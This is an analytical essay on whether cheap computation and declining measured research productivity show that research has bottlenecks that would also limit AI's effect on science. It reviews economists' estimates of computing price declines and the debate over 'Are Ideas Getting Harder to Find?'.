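# Cheap computation and stagnant research productivity: what the historical pattern says about bottlenecks in research

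## Cheap computation, slow science and the argument built on them

Economists who study long-run growth treat research as a kind of production, in which scientists, engineers, instruments and machines produce new ideas, from better seeds to faster chips. Computation is one of the inputs, and its price has collapsed since the 1970s, yet measured research productivity, which is roughly the progress each researcher delivers, has fallen. Some economists conclude from these two facts that research depends on steps that computers do not speed up, and that such steps will also limit artificial intelligence, however abundant it becomes. This conclusion strongly influences forecasts of what AI will do to science, but people who accept both facts disagree about whether it follows.

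In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones writes that each of us has about 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices (a routine operation behind much of statistics) at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls the slow steps "weak links". The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 built a model of production partly inspired by the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

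The figure of 100 million varies slightly between sources. In the published text, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones compares a desktop machine with the best computers of the early 1970s, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in their draft *Past Automation and Future A.I*, count 50 million times more transistors on a chip. This twofold difference does not affect the argument.

Jones contrasts this number with US income per person, which has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. He notes that many of these inventions took over some of the work of producing ideas, for instance through better scientific instruments, yet growth stayed at its old rate. But income per person is an indirect measure of science, because a discovery affects it only after becoming a product that firms adopt.

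Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University and a sometime co-author of Charles Jones, applies the same idea directly to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). His example is regression, the standard statistical method for estimating how one quantity moves with others. He writes that inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him his entire lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Our understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, which he takes as strong evidence that other steps hold it back. He suggests that anyone can test any field this way, by finding an important research step that is now done vastly better than before and asking whether progress exploded. He thinks the result is the same for telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers, and also for AlphaFold, the AI system that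 predicts the shapes of proteins, when drug design is considered as a whole.

He presents it as a thought experiment and offers no measure of how fast economics advances, so readers must judge it from their general knowledge of the subject. He also relies on statistical estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields. These estimates draw on differences between the people in research teams, not between the machines, which makes them better evidence in one way and worse in another.

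### The concepts in one example

Suppose an agronomist in 1950 tests new varieties of wheat. She spends a month choosing which varieties to compare, six months growing them in plots, and a month calculating by hand whether the differences in yield are more than chance. Each of these steps is a *task*, and a task's *cost share* is the fraction of the total cost spent on it. If her salary is the only expense, the calculation's cost share is one eighth, because it takes one of the eight months.

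If she has a computer that does the arithmetic in a second, the trial takes seven months, and over a career she finishes about 14 per cent more trials. A computer a million times faster would bring no further gain she could notice. The growing season is the main *bottleneck*. It was slow before, and now it accounts for nearly all of the wait. Arithmetic and growing are *complements*, because no amount of extra arithmetic makes up for a missing harvest. The computer and the pencil are *substitutes*, because either can do the sums.

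Most pairs of inputs are less clear-cut than these. If arithmetic were free, the agronomist might plant hundreds of small plots in a design too laborious to analyse by hand, and learn more from each season. A simulation might even predict some yields without planting anything. Computation would then replace part of the growing, and she would gain a lot more than 14 per cent. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution, and the dispute over bottlenecks is largely about how big it is.

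Cost shares help show whether computation complements other inputs or substitutes for them. In the wheat trial, spending on arithmetic drops from an eighth of the budget to almost nothing as arithmetic gets cheap, which is what happens with complements. If computation had been an easy substitute for fieldwork, the researcher would have moved money into it and its share would have risen. Jones and Tonetti look for the same pattern in the US private business sector. The share of income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the dot-com years of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though the quantity of computing grew enormously. They read the fall as what we would expect if computing and other inputs are complements. This is decent evidence, though the rise in the 1990s fits less neatly, since computers were getting cheaper then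 too, and the data cover businesses in general rather than laboratories.

*Research productivity* is the growth rate of some measured outcome divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If ten agronomists kept wheat yields rising by 2 per cent a year in 1950, and it takes twenty to do the same today, research productivity has halved. Because seed, land and computers also cost money, economists calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing the whole research budget by the wage of skilled workers.

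If the easy improvements in wheat have already been made, for example, research productivity can halve in this way even if each of the twenty finishes her trials faster than her predecessors did. So falling research productivity is not in itself a sign of a bottleneck. A bottleneck can explain why faster computers helped so little, but not why the same effort now yields less than it used to. That decline must have another cause, which may be hiding a real gain from computers.

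### The argument as a chain of premises

Neither Jones sets the reasoning out as a list. Benjamin Jones comes closest to holding all of it, and written out it runs like this:

1. Computation is an important input to research.
2. Computation became vastly cheaper.
3. Research progress did not accelerate in proportion.
4. So research tasks are complements, and the steps that computers do not perform have limited the pace.
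5. So abundant machine intelligence will also meet bottlenecks, and research will speed up far less than the machines improve.

Everyone in this debate agrees that computation became cheaper. Its importance to research is easier to grant for some fields than for others, and depends on what "important" means. An activity can be indispensable and still take up very little of the budget. If a field spent 1% of its money on calculation, even an enormous fall in the price of calculation would have reduced its total costs only slightly, and we would not need to assume that calculation and other research inputs are strong complements to explain why.

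The claim that progress did not accelerate has a more serious problem, because nobody can observe how science would have gone without computers. Charles Jones (2025) raised this difficulty in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He said that one reason no great invention lifted growth above 2 per cent may be that ideas are getting harder to find, so the economy needs the next big idea just to stay on trend. On that account, computers may have given research a large push that was offset by rising difficulty. The record would then look as flat as it does, and we could learn very little from it about complements. The inference from slow progress to complementary tasks is therefore contested, even among people who think research probably does have bottlenecks.

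The argument's last step, from computers to machine intelligence, is where economists and AI optimists disagree. It holds only if AI, like earlier computing, performs some research tasks and leaves the rest to people and instruments. Benjamin Jones does not assume this. In his model, the share of tasks that machines perform matters most, and he allows that an AI system able to take over most of what human researchers do could multiply the rate of progress many times. He expects the effect to vary by field. The gain could be enormous in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly the whole job, but modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work.

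Some historical evidence on this point helps both sides. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in US total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of machines and labour do not account for.) This suggests that better machines on a fixed set of tasks contributed little, and that most of the growth came from automating new tasks, which is what AI optimists expect AI to do. The estimate deserves some caution because it depends on an assumed elasticity of substitution of 0.3, well into the range of complements, and on a measure of past automation that they got by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call that measurement "heroic" themselves.

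One can also reach the conclusion about AI without historical evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* assumes that thinking and physical capabilities are complements, so the returns to extra intelligence level off in its model. That view is coherent, but it assumes the complementarity that the record on computers was supposed to establish.

Critics have mostly challenged the forecasts drawn from this reasoning. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take weak links. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) finds much of a talk by Charles Jones sensible but forecasts much faster growth. Jones's fastest scenario has economic growth reaching 13 per cent a year by 2040, while the post expects at least 30 per cent because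 it thinks automation will come earlier than Jones supposes.

### Why forecasters of AI care

These very large differences do not come from the strength of the bottlenecks alone. Jones and Tonetti run their model forward under two scenarios, both with weak links. When AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. When the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. A forecast of AI-driven acceleration in science therefore needs estimates of both how much work machines will take over and how much the remaining work will slow progress.

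Economists borrowed their name for this problem from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that we talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra progress that comes from adding a bit more intelligence while everything else stays the same. He compares this to an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. He wrote that the question to ask of any piece of research is "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Benjamin Jones uses the passage as the epigraph of his paper and builds his model partly to answer that question.

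Amodei lists many factors that could limit what more intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, laws and habits slow things down, and physics sets some absolute limits. He still expects biology to speed up enormously, and thinks a larger number of talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries there tenfold or more. He expects the other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, and intelligence to get around many of them later, for example by developing a test in cell cultures that replaces one in live animals. He calls all of this guesswork, and he runs a company that sells AI. In the terms of the wheat trial, he is betting that factors that look like complements today will turn out to have substitutes.

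He also complains that biologists who doubt AI think of it as a tool for analysing data, when he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them, and invents new methods. His complaint bears directly on the analogy with computers because it rests on the difference between computation and *cognitive labour*. Computation here means running calculations and simulations that somebody has already specified. Cognitive labour is the thinking around them, such as choosing the question, designing the trial, and noticing that a result looks odd. People have done nearly all of this thinking until now, and AI systems are beginning to do some.

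The computer took over the agronomist's month of arithmetic but not her month of planning. An AI system might take over the planning too, which would shorten the trial from seven months to six. Similarly, the steps that Charles Jones names as still slow in his line about matrices, deciding which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, are cognitive labour. People still had to do this kind of work during the half-century of cheap computation, so that period provides no direct test of what would happen if AI could do it.

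In the San Francisco talk, Jones described giving o1 Pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a growth problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. It returned five pages of correct equations in five minutes. He added that he had been somewhat lucky, since the model also makes mistakes, and called it an "intriguing possibility" that such systems could one day do everything he does. The price of "intelligence" from language models has already fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, whose abstract Taylor (2026) reprints in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. The wheat would still need six months to grow, unless the same systems could learn from seedlings or a simulation what now takes a harvest to learn.

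## How far the price of computation has fallen

The fall in the price of computation is the best-supported premise in the argument, but estimates of its size range from a factor of ten to tens of trillions, mostly because they measure different things over different periods. William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) provides the longest careful series, from clerks with pencils in 1850 to personal computers in 2006.

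### From the clerk to the personal computer

His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person doing arithmetic. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two such numbers in 80 seconds has one unit, and a machine that does the same work a thousand times faster has a thousand. He gathered data on 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to Dell desktops. No single test suits all of them, so he uses different measures for different periods and links the results into one series. For machines before about 1944 he relies on the time they took to add, since most of them did little else. For early electronic computers he uses formulas that combine speed with memory and word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once). For recent computers he uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of timed programs for tasks such as file compression,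 chess and fluid dynamics.

A chain with so many links could accumulate errors, so he also compared the two ends directly. His colleague Ray Fair ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer, and the timings implied that it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The chained index gave 410 billion. The agreement is reassuring, though the check covers only arithmetic.

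To get a price, he divides the hourly cost of owning and running a machine by the work it does in an hour. He assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, a real interest rate of 10 per cent and depreciation of 10 per cent. He then adjusts for inflation in two ways. Dividing by the general price level gives the cost of a computation in terms of other goods, and dividing by wages gives its cost in hours of labour. The second measure is more relevant to a laboratory choosing between hiring an assistant and buying a machine.

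Between 1850 and 2006, the speed of computing rose by a factor of about 2 trillion. The price of a computation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion relative to other goods and 73 trillion relative to wages. The wage figure is about ten times larger because an hour's pay bought about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850. The paper's abstract gives the full range as 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

Almost all of the fall in the price of computation happened after the Second World War. In 1909 the Burroughs company showed that a clerk with its adding machine worked six times as fast as one without. As late as 1946, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in a contest in Tokyo. He added 50 numbers in 75 seconds, against 120 for the calculator. Nordhaus estimates that productivity in computing grew about 3 per cent a year before the 1940s, probably about as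 fast as in the rest of the economy. His statistical test places the break in 1944, though it cannot distinguish that year from nearby years.

He reports growth in logarithms, which make large falls look bigger than they do in ordinary percentages. Converted to percentages, the price of a computation fell by about 36 per cent a year in the decade after 1945. The decline slowed to about 19 per cent a year between 1975 and 1985, then sped up to about 52 per cent a year over the next decade. By comparison, the price of electricity relative to wages fell by only about 6 per cent a year in electricity's first half-century.

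The figures for early machines are rough, and estimates for the same device can differ by a factor of three, but this hardly matters when the total fall in price is by a factor of trillions. The choice of benchmark matters more. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose about 180-fold on a benchmark designed for personal computers and nearly 500-fold on his own index. None of the benchmarks weights its programs by their economic importance. He thinks his index probably understates the fall, because no amount of money could have bought many of today's computations a century ago.

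### Slower progress since 2000

Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton of the University of Cambridge extended the series to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). They matched benchmark scores for central processors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, to the chips' prices. The price of computation fell by about 36 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, and 3 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. (Their own figures look smaller because they report base-10 logarithms.) The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates the slowdown to 2010 instead of the mid-2010s.

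The 3 per cent is an average of four benchmarks. On one of them, which times single tasks in scientific-style arithmetic, computation became more expensive after 2015, and this lowers the average a lot. The other three show a fall of about 9 per cent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the chip shortages of the pandemic may have raised prices.

Around 2004, heat and power limits stopped processors from running at ever higher clock speeds, so manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores help with work that can be divided into independent pieces. From 2000 to 2022, the price of that kind of work fell nearly a thousandfold, while the price of getting one task done quickly fell just over tenfold. A researcher with thousands of separate simulations to run therefore gained far more than one whose calculations each depend on the one before.

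Graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI, kept improving faster. Their price per operation fell about 28 per cent a year before 2015 and 17 per cent a year afterwards. Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimates that computation became about 100 times cheaper between 2000 and 2022 if GPUs spread slowly, and closer to 300 times if they spread fast. She and Coyle had to guess how fast GPUs spread because they found no direct evidence of how much work each kind of chip does.

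The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The price of a given amount of performance therefore fell by about a third each year, close to the pace for ordinary processors in the early 2000s. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

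They also use purchase prices, but many researchers rent chips, and rents rose in 2026. In August the Russian-language report *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026) cited data from the firm Silicon Data showing that the hourly rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip then several years old, had risen from just under $2 in January to nearly $3. Later figures from another tracker, Ornn Data, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, put the rise since January at 35 per cent for the H100 and 120 per cent for the newer B200. Silicon Data's B200 prices had risen by less than a fifth by August, so both trackers' figures should be treated with caution. But both show increases, so computation on a given chip became more expensive for renters even as chip designers kept increasing the amount of computation a dollar could buy.

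### Why official price indices fall more slowly

Government statistics show a much smaller fall in computer prices. From 1969 to 2004 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis index for computers and peripherals fell by about 17 per cent a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus finds a fall of about 40 per cent a year over nearly the same period. Over 35 years, the official rate makes computers about 700 times cheaper, and Nordhaus's makes computation about 50 million times cheaper.

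Nordhaus prices performance alone for two reasons. The first is that the statisticians' method can go wrong. They estimate what each feature of a computer is worth, such as its clock speed, memory and disk, and adjust the price as the features improve. This works only if the prices of the parts reflect what each part adds to the computing power that users want. Nordhaus avoids the problem by timing the work computers do, and he notes that the official indices of the day contained no performance measure. The second reason is that pricing performance alone was more practical over such a long span. Of the six features that mattered most to computer users in 1999, only performance and memory can be traced back more than a few decades.

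The other reason is that the price of a modern computer covers much more than computation. In late 2005 an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel processor, and the rest of the money went on the disk, the software, the case and so on. But this cannot explain much of the gap with the official index, which is about 32 points in logarithmic terms. He calculates that if computation made up all of a computer's price in 1965 but only a quarter in 2005, leaving out the extras would raise the yearly fall from 45 to 48 per cent on the same scale. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the two methods measure quality.

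A third problem arose after his data end. The official Producer Price Index for chips used a "matched-model" method, which follows the price of the same chip over time. During the 2000s Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips, and Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling*, argue that this probably biased the method. A buyer could get far more performance from a new model at a similar price, but an index that compares each model only with itself misses this gain. On the paper's preferred quality-adjusted measure, microprocessor prices fell by 43 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell by 8 per cent.

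That 43 per cent is well above the 19 per cent a year that Coyle and Hampton find for 2005 to 2015, so better methods can give different answers. After 2015, Coyle and Hampton's average no longer differs significantly from the official index. The official figures are a reasonable guide to the cost of equipping an office, but Nordhaus's method is clearly better for the cost of inverting a matrix.

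### Reconciling the multiples

| What changed | Period | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, compared with a person | 1850–2006 | 2 trillion | Nordhaus |
| Computations per dollar | 1850–2006 | 7.1 trillion | Nordhaus |
| Computations per hour's wage | 1850–2006 | 73 trillion | Nordhaus |
| Speed of the median machine | 1970s to 2000–06 | 11,000 | Calculated from Nordhaus |
| Computations per dollar, median machine | 1970s to 2000–06 | 4.3 million | Calculated from Nordhaus |
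| Transistors on a desktop | 1970s to today | 100 million | Jones |
| Computations per dollar, ordinary processors | 2000–2022 | 10 to 1,000 | Hampton |
| Peak performance per dollar, AI chips | 2016–2025 | 37 | Epoch AI |

The two rows that start in the 1970s describe the same machines. They got about 11,000 times faster, but they also changed from expensive institutional equipment to household goods, so the price of a computation fell about 400 times further than speed rose. The speed figure is the right one for how long a job takes, and the price figure for what it costs.

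Charles Jones's figure of 100 million is a count of transistors, not a measure of speed or price. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him on 100 million times the "computing power" and two sentences later describes a scenario in which computing power becomes 100 million times "cheaper". The difference matters little here, because multiplying the 4.3 million in the table by the roughly tenfold fall that Coyle and Hampton find from 2005 to 2022 gives tens of millions. But transistor counts have not tracked performance reliably. Performance grew faster than Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, from 1982 to 2001, and has grown more slowly since 2000.

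The measured fall in price also depends on which operation is counted. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several older datasets and finds that since the 1940s the number of machine instructions a dollar buys has grown tenfold roughly every five years, while the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimal points, which scientists mostly need) has grown tenfold only every 7.7 years. Over 70 years, the totals differ by a factor of about 100,000. Part of the difference may come from the datasets, but the faster rate may not apply to a scientist who simulates fluids.

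### Price, quantity and use in research

All of these multiples measure price or capacity. The argument about bottlenecks depends on how much computation researchers use, because cheap computation can speed up research only if they use more of it.

We know a fair amount about the quantity of computation that the whole economy buys. Nordhaus estimates that in 1900 American workers had about a thousandth of a unit of computing power for each hour they worked, with one unit equal to a person calculating by hand. By the middle of the century they had about one unit, and by 2005 about a trillion. He warns against reading this as a trillionfold benefit. As computation gets cheaper, people use it for less and less valuable things, until the last calculation is worth about as little as it costs. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 per cent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3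 per cent in 2000, which is a large rise but nothing like the rise in computing power. (The share of income that computers earn is a separate measure.)

Sales of AI computing power have grown faster than its price has fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Better value per dollar accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so the remaining factor of about 1.7 must come from buyers spending more. These figures count chips sold, some of which are not yet running.

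The amount of computation that research uses is the least known of the three. There seems to be no long-run series of computation used by scientists across fields, and Coyle and Hampton complain about the lack of usage data even for the economy as a whole. AI research is a partial exception, because outsiders can estimate the computation used to train large models.

The best historical evidence outside AI comes from supercomputing, which scientists use for problems such as climate prediction and astrophysics. Nordhaus reports that the speed of the world's fastest machine rose from 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006. That is an increase of about 4,700 times, or 87 per cent a year, which was faster than the growth for smaller computers in his sample. These figures cover only the top machine's capacity, and defence agencies and oil companies also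 use supercomputers. Nordhaus also suspects that builders tuned their machines to the speed test.

Supercomputer users also don't pay the price in his main series. In 2002 IBM listed a supercomputer at $50 million, which made each unit of speed about 34 times as expensive as on a 2004 Dell. So a climate modeller may have faced a different price from an economist running regressions on a laptop, and probably used far more of the computing capacity she bought. The agronomist with her wheat plots might need only one modest calculation a season, as in 1950, however powerful her computer. If she leaves the rest of its capacity idle, her slow progress is weak evidence of what extra computation could do for wheat.

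## How research productivity is measured and how far it has fallen

Nobody knows how much computation scientists have used, but economists have long records of what research costs and, in some fields, what it achieves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of the two. Charles Jones, one of its four authors, also supplied the figure of 100 million times more transistors. A working paper of the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains the calculations in detail.

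### Growth divided by researchers

Their method starts from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

Economists can calculate research productivity from the growth rate and the number of researchers without identifying individual ideas, because they define an idea as whatever raises the outcome being measured by a fixed percentage. Steady percentage growth therefore means, by definition, a steady flow of ideas.

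"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests an assumption common in models of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed rate. If that were true, research productivity would stay constant, and a country that permanently doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate.

Moore's Law is the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" A doubling of transistors every two years is growth of about 35 per cent a year on the logarithmic scale that economists use, or 41 per cent in ordinary terms. The paper treats that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. It estimates the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wage of skilled workers. This estimate rose 18-fold over the period. If the research workforce of 1971 is one unit, that unit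 produced 35 points of growth a year. By 2014 the same growth took 18 units, so each produced about two points. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

The 18-fold fall depends on which research is counted. Intel, for example, makes many things besides denser chips. Counting each firm's research in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors gives an 8-fold fall, and another reasonable method gives a 26-fold fall. Using Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but this number means little because Intel was a young company in 1971 and did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research.

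They repeated the calculation for the whole US economy, four crops, several diseases and a large sample of listed firms. These are some of the results in the working paper:

| Outcome | Period | Effective researchers | Research productivity | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s to 2000–14 | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | −5.1% |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | −6.8% |
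| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | −9.9% |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | −6.1% |
| Wheat yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 4-fold | −3.3% |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Years of life saved from cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | −0.6% |
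| Years of life saved from heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | −7.2% |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades between 1980 and 2015 | up 4-fold | down 9-fold | −11.1% |

Most of the 41-fold fall in the first row comes from a 23-fold rise in the number of effective researchers. Total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.82 per cent a year in the 1930s to 1.01 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014, which accounts for less than a factor of two. For this row the economists measured research by national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. Firms buy software for payrolls as well as for laboratories, so some of the measured rise is probably not research.

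The crop figures are more precise, because farm statistics include yields and governments record much of the research spending. Yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year while the research effort behind them multiplied. Cotton is an exception, since its research became more productive if the effort includes work on pesticides and herbicides.

Spending data for individual diseases are hard to find, so the economists counted scientific publications or clinical trials instead of researchers. In cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one by 2006. New drug approvals per effective researcher fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014.

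The firm-level results are the weakest, since a company's sales can grow for many reasons unrelated to its research. The economists also dropped decades in which a firm's sales shrank, reasoning that innovation does not make a firm shrink. Relaxing that rule reduced the estimated fall from ninefold to between sixfold and eightfold. Research productivity rose at 12 to 22 per cent of firms, depending on the sample.

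Research productivity can fall quickly in a field that still has room to improve. For each 1 per cent improvement in chip density, research productivity in semiconductors fell by only about 0.2 per cent. The same ratio for the whole economy is more than 3. By that standard, progress in chips has been among the easiest to sustain. Research productivity there fell quickly because the industry kept adding researchers, which was worthwhile because chips improved so much.

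Twice as many researchers may also produce less than twice as many ideas, because they duplicate each other's work. The economists allowed for this by raising the number of researchers to the power of three-quarters. With this adjustment, research productivity falls by about 4 per cent a year instead of 5 for the economy, and by 5.1 per cent instead of 6.8 for chips. For cancer publications, a small fall becomes a small rise.

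### What happens to computers in the calculation

Dividing research spending by scientists' wages gives a measure of effort that doesn't count the extra equipment the money buys when equipment gets cheaper. A hypothetical wheat-breeding laboratory in 1975 with eight scientists paid $20,000 each and a computing bill of $40,000 would spend $200,000 and count as ten effective researchers. If decades later it still had eight scientists, now paid $100,000 each, and spent $200,000 on computing, its budget would be $1 million. At the new wage it would still count as ten effective researchers, even if its computing budget bought a million times more arithmetic.

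An accountant could instead track the physical quantity of each input and weight its growth by its share of the budget. A millionfold increase in an input with a fifth of the budget would then raise total research inputs about 16-fold, so the laboratory's research productivity would look about 16 times lower than under the economists' method.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages because they want to know whether a constant number of people can sustain constant growth. If they divided by the general price level, research productivity would seem to fall in any growing economy, because research budgets grow as an economy gets richer even if the same share of people do research. They got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead of graduates' earnings.

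The laboratory's spending on computers counts as effort, but their falling price doesn't, so any benefit from cheap computation has to show up in the growth rate. If better statistics help the breeders raise wheat yields faster with the same ten effective researchers, measured research productivity rises. Bloom and colleagues make the same point about semiconductors, where ideas borrowed from other fields would raise measured productivity.

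Half a century of cheaper computation should have raised these numbers, but they fell. If computers doubled what a wheat breeder could achieve, then without them productivity would have fallen to half the level in the table. Either computers helped little or something else got much worse, such as the difficulty of finding ideas, and it is impossible to tell which from this measure alone.

The timing of the decline faintly suggests that computers helped. Research productivity for the whole economy fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold of that came after the 1980s. It even rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, as productivity growth recovered during the computer boom. This is suggestive at best, since growth also slumped in the 1970s for reasons that had little to do with research.

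The choice of cases may also understate how much cheap computation has helped research. Bloom and colleagues considered studying gene sequencing, whose price has collapsed, but Moore's Law had contributed to the collapse and they saw no clear way to combine the two kinds of research. Their concern is reasonable, but the omission excludes a field where cheap computation plainly mattered. The medical rows are also of little use for judging the effect of computers, because they count papers and trials instead of spending.

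### The benchmark is a choice

The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong raised the most basic objection almost immediately. In *Should-Read* (2017), a short note on the Equitable Growth site, he accepted that progress was getting harder by the economists' measure but asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But the choice of assumption can reverse the result. In a 2021 online essay, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues recalculated the Moore's Law case assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so on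 that assumption research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

They also complain that Bloom and colleagues change the definition of an idea from case to case. For chips, crops and the whole economy, an idea is a percentage improvement. For medicine it is a fixed number of years of life, because life expectancy has risen by a steady number of years per decade. If researchers define an idea to match the past pace of progress, the flow of ideas will always look steady, and measured research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

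The four economists replied, in a response that Guzey and colleagues published with the essay, that ideas have no natural unit. They focus on percentage growth because it underlies the rise in living standards. They add that if an outcome grows by only a constant amount while research effort multiplies, percentage growth is certainly getting harder to sustain.

I think this reply mostly works outside semiconductors.

 

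Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields have grown by a fairly steady number of bushels, and US total factor productivity by a fairly steady amount since 1950. If we measure yield growth in bushels instead of percentages, research productivity for wheat fell about sixfold instead of twelvefold, because yields gained about the same number of bushels each year while the number of seed researchers grew sixfold. For corn it fell about 23-fold instead of 52-fold. Measuring absolute instead of percentage gains changes the size of these declines, but it turns a decline into an increase only for chips.

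### Disputes about the counts

Guzey and colleagues also consider total factor productivity a terrible measure of innovation. It fell by about 2 per cent in the US between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 per cent and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though income per person had doubled. Free products such as Wikipedia add little to the measure, and can even reduce measured output when they replace something people used to buy.

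These are good reasons to distrust the figure for any one decade, but they can't plausibly account for the whole long decline. The effective number of researchers grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so research productivity would have stayed constant only if true productivity growth in the 2000s had been about 42 per cent a year. Even at 5 per cent, five times the official figure, research productivity would have fallen about eightfold.

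The 18-fold figure for chips is easier to criticize. Bloom and colleagues count research at Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but don't manufacture them. In the broad count, these three firms account for the equivalent of 102,000 researchers in 2014. An engineer who had worked for two of the firms in the data told Guzey and colleagues that much of the industry's research goes into sensors, power supplies and other products for which transistor density hardly matters.

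Guzey and colleagues show how far such corrections might go, starting from the economists' own narrow estimate of an 8-fold fall. If half of semiconductor research now has nothing to do with density, the fall is 4-fold. If the best engineers have also moved to software companies and the average researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, there has been no fall. If old companies are also half as efficient, research productivity has doubled.

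They call this exercise hypothetical and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The size of the step from 8 to 4 is a guess, but the evidence on sensors and chip designers makes some correction reasonable. The talent step is much more speculative. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing by wages already adjusts for talent, since less able researchers earn less, but wages are a poor guide to research ability. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average male graduate earned about $20,500. If bureaucracy means that a firm needs twice as many researchers for the same result, its research productivity really has halved, so the final step is not a correction.

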